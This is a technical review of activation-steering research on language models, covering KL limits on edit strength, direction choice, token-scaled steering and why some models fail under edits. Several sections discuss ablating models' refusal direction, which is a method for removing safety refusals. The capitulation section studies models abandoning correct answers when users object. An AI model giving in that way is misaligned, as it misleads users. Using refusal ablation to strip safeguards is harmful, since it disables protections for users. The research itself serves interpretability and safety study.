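Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used a KL limit to set the strength of additive steering. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and reasoning models often pad it with repeated checks. The researchers took 50 mathematics questions, each with a long solution by the model and a short one by GPT-4o. They averaged the differences between the two solutions' last-token activations across the questions, then added a multiple of this average at every token the model generated.

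To get a guarantee, they replaced the approximation with an upper bound. The largest eigenvalue of F never exceeds ½, so the KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of the score change. They split that change into a linear part of length γa, where a = ‖Jv‖, and a remainder due to curvature. If J changes by at most L per unit of movement, the remainder is at most ½Lγ². Therefore

KL ≤ ¼(γa + ½Lγ²)².

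The paper multiplies this out, drops the γ⁴ term, solves a cubic equation for γ and shrinks the answer by a safety factor. But the right-hand side is a perfect square, so setting it equal to ε and solving a quadratic gives the largest allowed strength directly:

γ = (√(a² + 4L√ε) − a) / L.

When the curvature is zero, both approaches give γ = 2√ε/a. Azizi and colleagues set ε to 0.001 nats, a hundredth of the usual limit for filters. Over a 1,500-token solution, 0.001 nats per token would still add up to 1.5 nats.

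The estimates of a and L weaken the guarantee. The estimate of a is the median over 50 activations, so about half of all activations are more sensitive than estimated. The estimate of L is the 95th percentile of the curvatures at those activations, but the proof needs the maximum curvature along the whole path of the edit.

The bound is also very loose, because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose an edit shifts each of 100,000 scores at random by about 0.1. The quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats, while the bound gives 250 nats.

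The results are still good. The table compares the steered models with the same models unsteered, and with a prompt that asks for drafts of at most five words per step. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and test | Tokens: unsteered | Brief prompt | Steered | Accuracy: unsteered | Brief prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 3,984 | 1,852 | 1,543 | 88.8 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
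| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 1,080 | 550 | 536 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Llama-8B, MATH500 | 3,554 | 3,028 | 2,353 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 2,610 | 914 | 850 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 4,508 | 3,400 | 2,222 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 1,530 | 1,116 | 830 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

Steering cut the length by 34% to 67% and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, well within sampling error. The brief prompt alone produced more than half of that reduction in four of the six cases. The calibration questions came from the same benchmarks as the test, but a vector computed on one benchmark worked nearly as well on the other, so leakage can't explain much of the effect.

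It is less clear that the KL limit is responsible for this result. If the bound held at 0.001 nats, the vector of score changes would have a length of at most 0.063, and the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities would change by at most 9%. That seems too small a change to shorten a solution by more than half. The effect may build up through attention to earlier edited tokens. There may also be a mismatch of scale, because the derivation assumes a vector of length one, while the method adds the average difference without normalizing it. Azizi and colleagues do not report the steered models' actual KL, which would settle the question.

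In a sweep of strengths for Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy began to fall close to the computed value of 0.275. This is encouraging, but it is only one model on one test. The computed strengths for the other two models were 0.46 and 0.50.

### Choosing the direction

So far the direction of v has been fixed, and KL has set only its length. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the quadratic form to choose the direction. The matrix G = JᵀFJ gives the value of q for any direction v, since q = vᵀGv. G acts as a metric that measures the size of a step by its effect on the output instead of its length.

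Let g be the gradient of a concept score, so that a step δ raises the score by about g·δ. Among all steps that raise it by a chosen amount ρ, the one with the smallest ½δᵀGδ is

δ = ρ·G⁻¹g / (gᵀG⁻¹g).

A two-dimensional example shows how much this can reduce the KL. Let G have the two values from before, 0.8 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second, and let g = (1, 0.5). The shortest step that raises the concept score by 1 is (0.8, 0.4), which points along g. Its KL is ½(0.8 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.16) = 0.26 nats. The formula gives (0.2, 1.6), which raises the score by the same amount with a KL of only 0.08 nats, although the step is almost twice as long.

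No other direction can beat this one within the quadratic approximation, and a difference of means can match it only by pointing the same way. Experiments have to show whether the advantage holds at the strengths used in practice. In GPT-2 Small, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of G differ by a factor of around ten million, so the effect of a small edit depends heavily on its direction. In two 8-billion-parameter models, a handful of directions out of 4,096 accounted for most of the effect on the output. This fits the finding that random directions do little damage, since a random direction barely overlaps with that handful.

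#### Intended and off-target change

Steering is supposed to change the output, so minimising total KL makes sense only if the intended change is held fixed. Wang and colleagues separate the intended change from the rest by dividing the vocabulary into concept tokens and all other tokens. Their concepts are changes in verb endings, such as from "run" to "runs", and the concept tokens are pairs of verb forms. The concept level is the share of the pairs' probability that lies on the target forms. For the off-target KL, they rescale the other tokens' probabilities to sum to one, both before and after the edit, and compute the KL divergence between the two distributions.

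Suppose the original probabilities are 0.60 for "run", 0.20 for "runs", 0.15 for "is" and 0.05 for "has", and an edit changes them to 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10. The concept level, which is the share of "runs" in the combined probability of "run" and "runs", rises from 0.25 to 0.75. "Is" and "has" had 75% and 25% of the remaining probability and now have half each, which gives an off-target KL of 0.13 nats. The total KL is 0.47 nats, and most of it comes from the intended shift from "run" to "runs".

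The rescaling can hide a large change in the model's output. If an edit cut the probabilities of "is" and "has" by the same factor to almost nothing, the off-target KL would be zero, even though the model could hardly write anything but a verb form.

Wang and colleagues prove that the step with the lowest total KL also has the lowest off-target KL, provided the edit changes the odds within every verb pair equally. They say that the measured off-target KL dominates the quantity in the proof when concept tokens have low total probability, and that their test contexts meet this condition. But they only accepted contexts whose three most likely next tokens were concept tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.7. The proof therefore only weakly supports the result for the measured off-target KL, and the main evidence for the method is experimental.

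#### Results against additive steering

The researchers steered 50 or 100 contexts per concept and layer towards concept levels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compared methods only at equal concept levels. The table gives the median, across cases, of the other method's off-target KL divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers.

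| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation addition from one pair | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack's procedure without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five rival methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

In about 70% of cases, FishBack had lower off-target KL than CAA, which uses a difference of means. The third row isolates the effect of the metric, because that version follows g with everything else unchanged.

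These ratios exclude cases where either method missed the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets, CAA 52% to 55%, and the version without G only 23% to 36%. At an early layer of GPT-2 Small, activation addition reached one in eight targets, so its ratio there describes only the cases where it worked.

About three quarters of the way through the larger models, the advantage largely disappeared. Only 1 of 18 comparisons was significant in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being more uniform across directions at that depth. The explanation fits Qwen, where the spread of eigenvalues fell sixfold between the middle and late layers. In Llama the spread was the same at both layers, yet the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 to 1. There was no such decline in GPT-2 Small, where all 18 comparisons were significant at layer 11 of 12.

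The researchers did not apply quite the optimal direction. G is nearly singular, so they first added a constant to its diagonal. They then forced the step to have a fixed cosine with g, 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, so that it always made progress on the concept. In the larger models, the median cosine before this adjustment was already 0.68 to 0.87. The adjustment therefore turned the step further from g than the formula gives, and removing it might improve the results.

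The quadratic form seems more reliable for choosing a direction than for setting a size. In an artificial model small enough for exact calculation, Wang and colleagues took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as the range over which they could guarantee the KL estimate. The computed direction still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum. The concept change in that test was small, so the result isn't evidence about strong steering. FishBack reaches large changes through up to 30 smaller steps, recomputing the direction after each one.

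This method takes a lot of compute. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a single next-token prediction takes the equivalent of about 340 partial forward passes, even when keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens and 50 directions of G. A 200-token answer would take about 68,000. The experiments also test only next-token predictions and verb endings, so they provide no evidence about tone or whether longer text stays coherent.

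### Strength that varies by token

Additive steering moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needs steering. Two methods from 2026 use a classifier rather than KL divergence to adjust the strength at each token.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to distinguish 32 sentences that show the unwanted behaviour from 32 control sentences that don't. Its output w, between 0 and 1, scales the edit. If T(h) is the activation after any existing steering method, the new activation is

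h′ = (1 − w)h + w·T(h).

The edit is nearly full strength on text that resembles the unwanted examples and close to zero, but never exactly zero, on text that resembles the controls. If the classifier cannot distinguish the two, every token gets about half the edit.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a hard threshold instead. A classifier finds a direction that separates, for example, compassionate answers from dismissive ones, and a boundary m along that direction. Let x be a token's component along the direction. If x is at or above m, the method leaves the token unchanged. The paper tests two rules for tokens below m. Target projection moves x to a fixed point among the compassionate answers. Mirror projection reflects x across the boundary to 2m − x, so the move is proportional to the distance from m.

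Suppose dismissive answers average −2, compassionate ones average 4, and the boundary is at 1. The table shows where each method moves three tokens. The scaled column uses w = 1/(1 + exp(2(x − 1))).

| Token starts at | Fixed addition | Scaled addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 3.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.01 | 4 | 4 |

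All four rules treat the clearly dismissive token the same way. Target projection moves the borderline token at 0.9 by 3.1 units, although it would leave a token at 1.1 unchanged. Mirror projection moves the token at 0.9 by 0.2 units. Because KL grows with the square of the move, mirror projection produces about 1/240 as much KL as target projection if q is the same, but it leaves borderline tokens borderline.

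#### What the scaled edit protects

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their method on reducing toxic language. For each method they compared, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%. These limits work like a KL limit, but use perplexity and MMLU instead of KL. Their comparison includes CAST, which steers only when the input meets a condition.

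| Model | Edit | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 25.5 | 13.65 | 60.8 |
| | CAA | 13.7 | 14.27 | 60.0 |
| | Scaled CAA | 8.6 | 14.16 | 59.8 |
| | CAST | 11.5 | 14.28 | 59.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 18.5 | 14.81 | 53.1 |
| | CAA | 4.5 | 15.52 | 51.8 |
| | Scaled CAA | 3.5 | 14.78 | 51.8 |
| | CAST | 14.1 | 14.83 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 10.66 | 74.2 |
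| | CAA | 14.2 | 11.12 | 73.1 |
| | Scaled CAA | 9.8 | 11.02 | 73.0 |
| | CAST | 11.1 | 11.12 | 74.3 |

Scaling lowered toxicity more than plain CAA did in all three models and raised perplexity slightly less, but it did not preserve MMLU accuracy any better. CAST preserved MMLU accuracy in Gemma and the larger Qwen model, presumably because it did not steer on those questions, but it reduced toxicity less.

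In a harmless version of the test, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a story about an old man and his two sons, the model drifted into programming terms with plain CAA but continued the story with scaled CAA at twice the strength. However, on a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, scaled CAA produced muddled text about files and numbers. The classifier limits the edit's effect on unrelated text, but it can't improve the output where the edit applies.

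On two Qwen models, the method generated text only 2% to 6% more slowly than plain CAA. The control set is the larger burden because it has to resemble the text that the user wants to protect.

#### Long conversations

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested fixed addition and both projection rules on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers used a system prompt to make the models dismissive or dishonest, and tested whether steering could restore the original behaviour. In single answers from Llama, the methods did about equally well, raising compassion scores to between 71 and 78 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 95. Coherence was similar partly because the researchers selected settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a normal prompt.

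The methods differed more over conversations of 5 to 10 turns. Fixed addition produced heavy repetition within and across turns, while the projection rules produced much less. Fixed addition also damaged general abilities most. Mirror projection preserved them best, and target projection did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty.

Both rules rely on a boundary between compassionate and dismissive answers. The classifier's examples include no unrelated text, such as recipes or computer code, so such text can fall on either side of m. Both rules will edit it if it falls below m. The control set in dynamically scaled steering addresses this problem, and adding ordinary text to the classifier's examples would probably help too.

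Neither method measures how strongly an edit affects the output. Two tokens with the same classifier score get the same treatment, even if one has q = 0.05 and the other q = 0.8. One could use the classifier to choose where to steer and cap the move at √(2ε/q) on benign tokens. Finding q would take two extra partial forward passes per token, far fewer than FishBack needs. The cap would still need to be checked against the measured KL wherever the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token.

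## Which models fail the limits

The same edit can be harmless in one model and ruin the output of another. A model can fail through excessive KL on benign prompts, collapse or under-firing, or because every candidate direction fails a test the researchers set in advance, and each of these four failures needs a different remedy.

Most of the evidence on collapse and under-firing comes from Dang and Ngo's last-layer experiments. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects, and reports no usable direction for it in five of eight models. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) reports a first-token KL of 2.088 nats for Qwen3-VL-4B under a raw direction. This is about twenty times the usual filter limit, but it was measured on Wikipedia text instead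 of chat prompts.

| Model | Edit and layer | Limit or measure | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B, 3B; Llama-3.2-1B, 3B | Capitulation direction, best layer | Separation score of at least 0.70 | No acceptable direction (0.57 to 0.68) | Aamir and Bin Adil |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Raw ablation | First-token KL | Excessive KL (2.088 nats) | Cristofano |
| Gemma-2-9B | Raw ablation, last layer | Repetitive outputs | Collapse (50%) | Dang and Ngo |
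| Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 | Raw ablation, middle layer | One printed example | Collapse | *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Raw ablation, last layer | First tokens changed on target prompts | Under-firing (8%) | Dang and Ngo |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw ablation, last layer | First tokens changed on target prompts | Under-firing (46%) | Dang and Ngo |
| Qwen3-4B | Raw ablation, last layer | Full answers to target prompts | Under-firing (behaviour changed in 7%) | Dang and Ngo |
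| Llama-3.1-8B | Capitulation direction, all layers | Rate of capitulation | Under-firing (no reliable change) | Aamir and Bin Adil |
| Gemma-2-2B; Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3B, 7B | Raw ablation, last layer | Repetition and benign rewrites | Little collapse, but 35% to 88% of benign answers rewritten | Dang and Ngo |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capitulation direction, all layers | Rate of capitulation | Partial effect (down 4.8 points) | Aamir and Bin Adil |
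| 13 Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama models | Filtered raw ablation, all layers | First-token KL below 0.1 nats | All pass (0.014 to 0.092) | Arditi and colleagues |

Some models fail with one combination of behaviour and edit but not with another. For example, Qwen2.5-3B had no acceptable direction for capitulation, but ablating its refusal direction caused neither collapse nor under-firing.

### Overlap and efficacy

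Dang and Ngo computed two predictors from stored activations, before the edited model generated any text. The first is the overlap between the raw direction and the benign mean. The second is the efficacy, the share of target prompts on which full-strength ablation changes the most likely next token:

η = share of target prompts where argmax ℓ(h′) ≠ argmax ℓ(h).

Argmax picks the token with the highest logit. If ablating a cheerfulness direction changes the top token on 45 of 50 cheerful prompts, the direction's efficacy is 0.9.

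The next table gives both predictors for refusal. "Preserved" is the share of benign answers, in percentage points, that the mean-out direction left intact and the raw direction rewrote. The predicted benefit is what Dang and Ngo expected from projecting out the benign mean. They made no prediction for the three pilot models, which they had used to develop the analysis.

| Model | Overlap | Efficacy | Predicted benefit | Preserved |
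|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 0.68 | None | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 0.96 | None | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.89 | (pilot) | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 0.92 | None | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.98 | Stronger effect on target | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.46 | (pilot) | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.08 | No more collapse | 18.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.98 | (pilot) | 40.3 |

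Ranking the models by overlap gives almost the same order as ranking them by the number of answers preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Only Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B swap places.

Overlap predicts how much projecting out the benign mean will help, but it is a weak guide to how much damage the raw direction does. Across the same eight models, the rank correlation between overlap and the number of benign answers the raw direction rewrote is only 0.38. Qwen2.5-0.5B has almost no overlap, yet about 60% of its benign answers changed with either the raw or the corrected direction. When overlap is low, the correction won't help much, and the edit may still fail a limit for some other reason.

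The correction can also strengthen the effect on the target prompts. This gain is larger in models with lower efficacy (correlation −0.95), because the raw direction left more room for improvement. The two Llama models, with efficacies below 0.6, gained a lot. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the share of target prompts with a changed first token from 8% to 79%. The other six models changed by less than three points.

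Low efficacy is a reliable sign of under-firing, but an edit with high efficacy can also under-fire, because it can change how an answer begins without changing what the model does next. In Qwen3-4B, the raw direction changed the first token on 96% of target prompts, but a classifier found the behaviour changed in only 7% of the full answers, compared with 2% without the edit. After the correction stopped Gemma-2-9B's loops, its answers also opened differently, but 116 of 240 then deflected the request in other words.

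Dang and Ngo need two predictors partly because they define overlap as an absolute value, which discards the sign that distinguishes Gemma-2-9B from Llama-3.2-3B. A signed overlap might also predict most of the under-firing, but not that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose efficacy is only 0.68 even though its overlap is close to zero.

### How far to trust the predictions

Dang and Ngo used cut-offs from the three pilot models to predict how the correction would affect five later models. They expected it to have no benefit below an overlap of 0.15, to strengthen the effect on the target between 0.15 and 0.40, and to stop collapse above 0.40. They count four of the five predictions as correct. They wrongly predicted a stronger effect on the target for Gemma-2-2B, which kept more benign answers but showed no such effect. The model's efficacy of 0.98 would have ruled out that prediction if the rule had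 taken efficacy into account.

Counting four of the five predictions as correct is generous. The prediction for Llama-3.2-3B was that the correction would fix collapse, but the raw direction under-fired and never made that model collapse. The correction did help a great deal, so the prediction was right that the model needed one but wrong about why. On a strict count, three of the five predictions were correct, and predicting "no benefit" for every model would have given the same score.

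Both correlations are based on eight models. For refusal, the four Qwen models have the lowest overlaps and the other four have the highest. Ranking the models by this split alone, with random order within each half, would still give an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with the answers preserved. The correlation of 0.98 is higher, but the extra evidence comes from the order within two groups of four.

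The evidence for the efficacy limit is weaker, because only two models fall below 0.6 and they are related. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that Meta made the small Llama-3.2 models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training them to imitate the 8B and 70B models. The two cases of under-firing at the first token may therefore count as only one. The evidence for the collapse threshold comes from Gemma-2-9B alone.

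The emotion experiments give some independent support for overlap. Across all 32 combinations of model and emotion, overlap had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reduction in unwanted token changes. However, the experiments used the same eight models and calculated the token changes with the last-layer formula rather than measuring them in generated answers.

### Giving in to the user

Aamir and Bin Adil asked each model trivia questions and then objected to its answers, for example with "Are you certain about that?" The objections were of four types (simple doubt, an appeal to authority, distress, and what other people think), with five wordings each. They computed a direction from the difference between the model's mean activations when it switched to a wrong answer and when it kept the right one. They used only questions on which the model had done both, so that the direction would not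 simply separate hard questions from easy ones.

Their acceptance test measures separation instead of KL, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They computed it on questions not used to fit the direction. To pass, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and had to beat the values the same procedure gave with shuffled labels.

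| Model | Questions used | AUROC | Test | Change in capitulation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | Fail | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | Fail | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | Fail | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | Pass | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | Pass | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | Fail | Not tested |
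| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | Fail | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | Pass | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Every model below 7 billion parameters failed. Four of the five failures scored better than their shuffled labels, so those models carry some information about whether they are about to give in, but not enough to pass. The exception, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had only 17 usable questions, so a clear result was unlikely either way.

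The researchers ablated one rejected direction, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found no reliable change in how often the model gave in. They conclude that the test identifies directions the model uses. The result for this model is weak evidence, because its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the effect they found in Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, which is about one standard error. Llama-3.1-8B provides a firmer comparison, because its interval excludes a drop of that size even though its direction passed the test. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee an effect, and it is unclear whether failing rules one out.

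The test measures how well a direction separates two outcomes, not how ablation affects the model's output on benign text. Even a useless direction could easily pass a KL filter, so these five models also shouldn't be counted as having failed a KL limit.

In the study's ablation experiment, 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs fell into repetition, both with and without the edit. The cause was the software that the researchers needed for editing activations. With their faster software, the same weights produced repetition in under 1% of cases. A collapse rate therefore means little without the rate for the unedited model on the same software.

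### KL scores in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues give the first-token KL of the direction that their filter selected in each model.

| Family | KL in nats, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.077 (1.8B), 0.069 (7B), 0.014 (14B), 0.034 (72B) |
| Yi | 0.046 (6B), 0.069 (34B) |
| Gemma | 0.067 (2B), 0.091 (7B) |
| Llama-2 | 0.073 (7B), 0.092 (13B), 0.036 (70B) |
| Llama-3 | 0.064 (8B), 0.021 (70B) |

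No model could fail here, because the filter had already removed every candidate at 0.1 nats or above. The number of candidates the filter rejected would better measure how difficult a model is, but the table doesn't show it.

Larger models tend to have lower KL. The three models with 70 billion parameters or more average 0.030 nats and the other ten average 0.066, and the rank correlation between size and KL is about −0.5. Part of this could come from the search, because models with more layers have more candidate directions, which improves the odds of finding one that combines a strong effect with a low KL. Within the Yi and Gemma pairs, the larger model has the higher KL.

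Llama-3-70B has the second-lowest KL in the table, but it only just met the separate condition that adding the direction must produce the behaviour. It scored 0.13, and any score above zero passes, while the other models scored between 1.1 and 7.7. A slightly stricter threshold would have ruled out the chosen direction despite its low KL.

### Family, size, architecture or training

A model's family does not reliably predict its overlap across behaviours. For refusal, the models do group by family. All four Qwen models have low overlaps, both Llama models under-fire, and both Gemma models have high overlaps and high efficacies. But the Qwen family, which has the lowest overlaps for refusal, has the highest when averaged over the four emotions in Dang and Ngo's data, at 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the Llama models and 0.12 for the Gemma models. Overlap also varies within a single model. In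 Llama-3.1-8B, it ranges from 0.02 for sadness to 0.33 for refusal.

Overlap doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size either. For refusal, it rises in Gemma from 0.32 at 2 billion parameters to 0.47 at 9 billion, but falls in Llama from 0.44 at 3 billion to 0.33 at 8 billion. In Qwen2.5, the 3-billion-parameter model has a higher overlap than both the smaller and the larger model.

Capitulation shows the clearest effect of size, since every failure is in a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters. The separation score rises gradually with size in Llama, but in Qwen it stays flat up to 3 billion parameters and then jumps. The three Llama models are not independent, so the rise may partly reflect what the smaller two inherited from the largest. The score drops again in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model gives in so rarely that there were fewer examples from which to compute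 a direction.

Architecture might seem to explain the collapse of Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, because a recurrent network carries a running state from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* tested ten models, and this is the only one for which it prints nonsense. After inspecting the activations, the researchers concluded that ablation was far too strong an intervention in this network, unlike in Llama 2. A raw direction with a large component along the benign mean would have that effect in any architecture, and Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary transformer, also collapses. The paper gives neither an overlap nor a collapse rate for the RWKV model, so recurrence and overlap are both possible causes. (The printed sample doesn't repeat, so a compression test might well have missed it.)

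The Gemma-2 models also have unusual features, such as a cap that squeezes the final logits into the range from −30 to 30. The cap keeps the logits in the same order, so it can't cause a collapse under greedy decoding. Gemma-2-2B shares its design with Gemma-2-9B and had nearly the same collapse index, so the design may bring both models close to the limit, but it doesn't explain why only one exceeded it.

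Training is the remaining explanation, and it is plausible but almost untested. Aamir and Bin Adil found that simple doubt tended to sway the Qwen models more than emotional appeals did, while the larger Llama models showed the opposite pattern. They take this as a sign that training data or later fine-tuning influences capitulation, but it is evidence about the behaviour rather than the directions. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would give one base model several kinds of chat training and compute the overlap and efficacy after each.

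The prompts may matter as much as the model. In the one model Braun tested, steering reliability varied widely between behaviours, mainly because the activation differences pointed in inconsistent directions, while variation in their length mattered much less. Steering also worked better where the two sets of activations separated cleanly along the line between their means. A researcher who gets a weak direction from one set of prompts has to try another set to tell whether the model or the prompts are the cause.

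### Results that cannot be compared

Whether a model passes or fails can depend on the edited layer alone. Gemma-2-9B collapsed on half of its target prompts when the edit was at the last layer, but its repetition score was 0.00 in *Selective Steering*, where ablation was one of the comparison methods. Arditi and colleagues searched the first four fifths of each network for a good direction, and their choices ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2-70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen-72B. Their results show how well a model can do with a carefully chosen direction. Dang and Ngo always used the last layer without searching, so their results show what happens with a fixed procedure. Llama-3-8B passing the filter therefore doesn't contradict Llama-3.1-8B under-firing at the last layer, even setting aside that they are different models.

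Whether a model fails also depends on the benign text used to measure KL. The same shift in the logits usually produces less KL on the stock opening of a chat answer than in the middle of an encyclopaedia article, so a limit of 0.1 nats is usually stricter on encyclopaedia text.

Using the same KL everywhere wouldn't solve the problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at a fixed KL on neutral sentences, but sets that KL separately for each model and concept. This allows a fair comparison of two directions within one model, but doesn't support a ranking of models. According to the paper, equal KL on neutral text also need not mean equal disruption of a particular task.

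Whether a model passes can also depend on the measure used. Mean-out ablation in Gemma-2-2B changed the first token on only 4% of benign prompts, so it would probably pass a first-token check, but it would fail a limit on rewritten answers.

Numerical precision can shift results by more than some of the effects under study. When Aamir and Bin Adil switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and kept the model, prompts and decoding the same, more than one in ten of their labels for the model's behaviour changed, so they ran everything at 32 bits. Comparisons between models need the same precision throughout, because a five-point effect that appears at one precision but not at another could come from the arithmetic.
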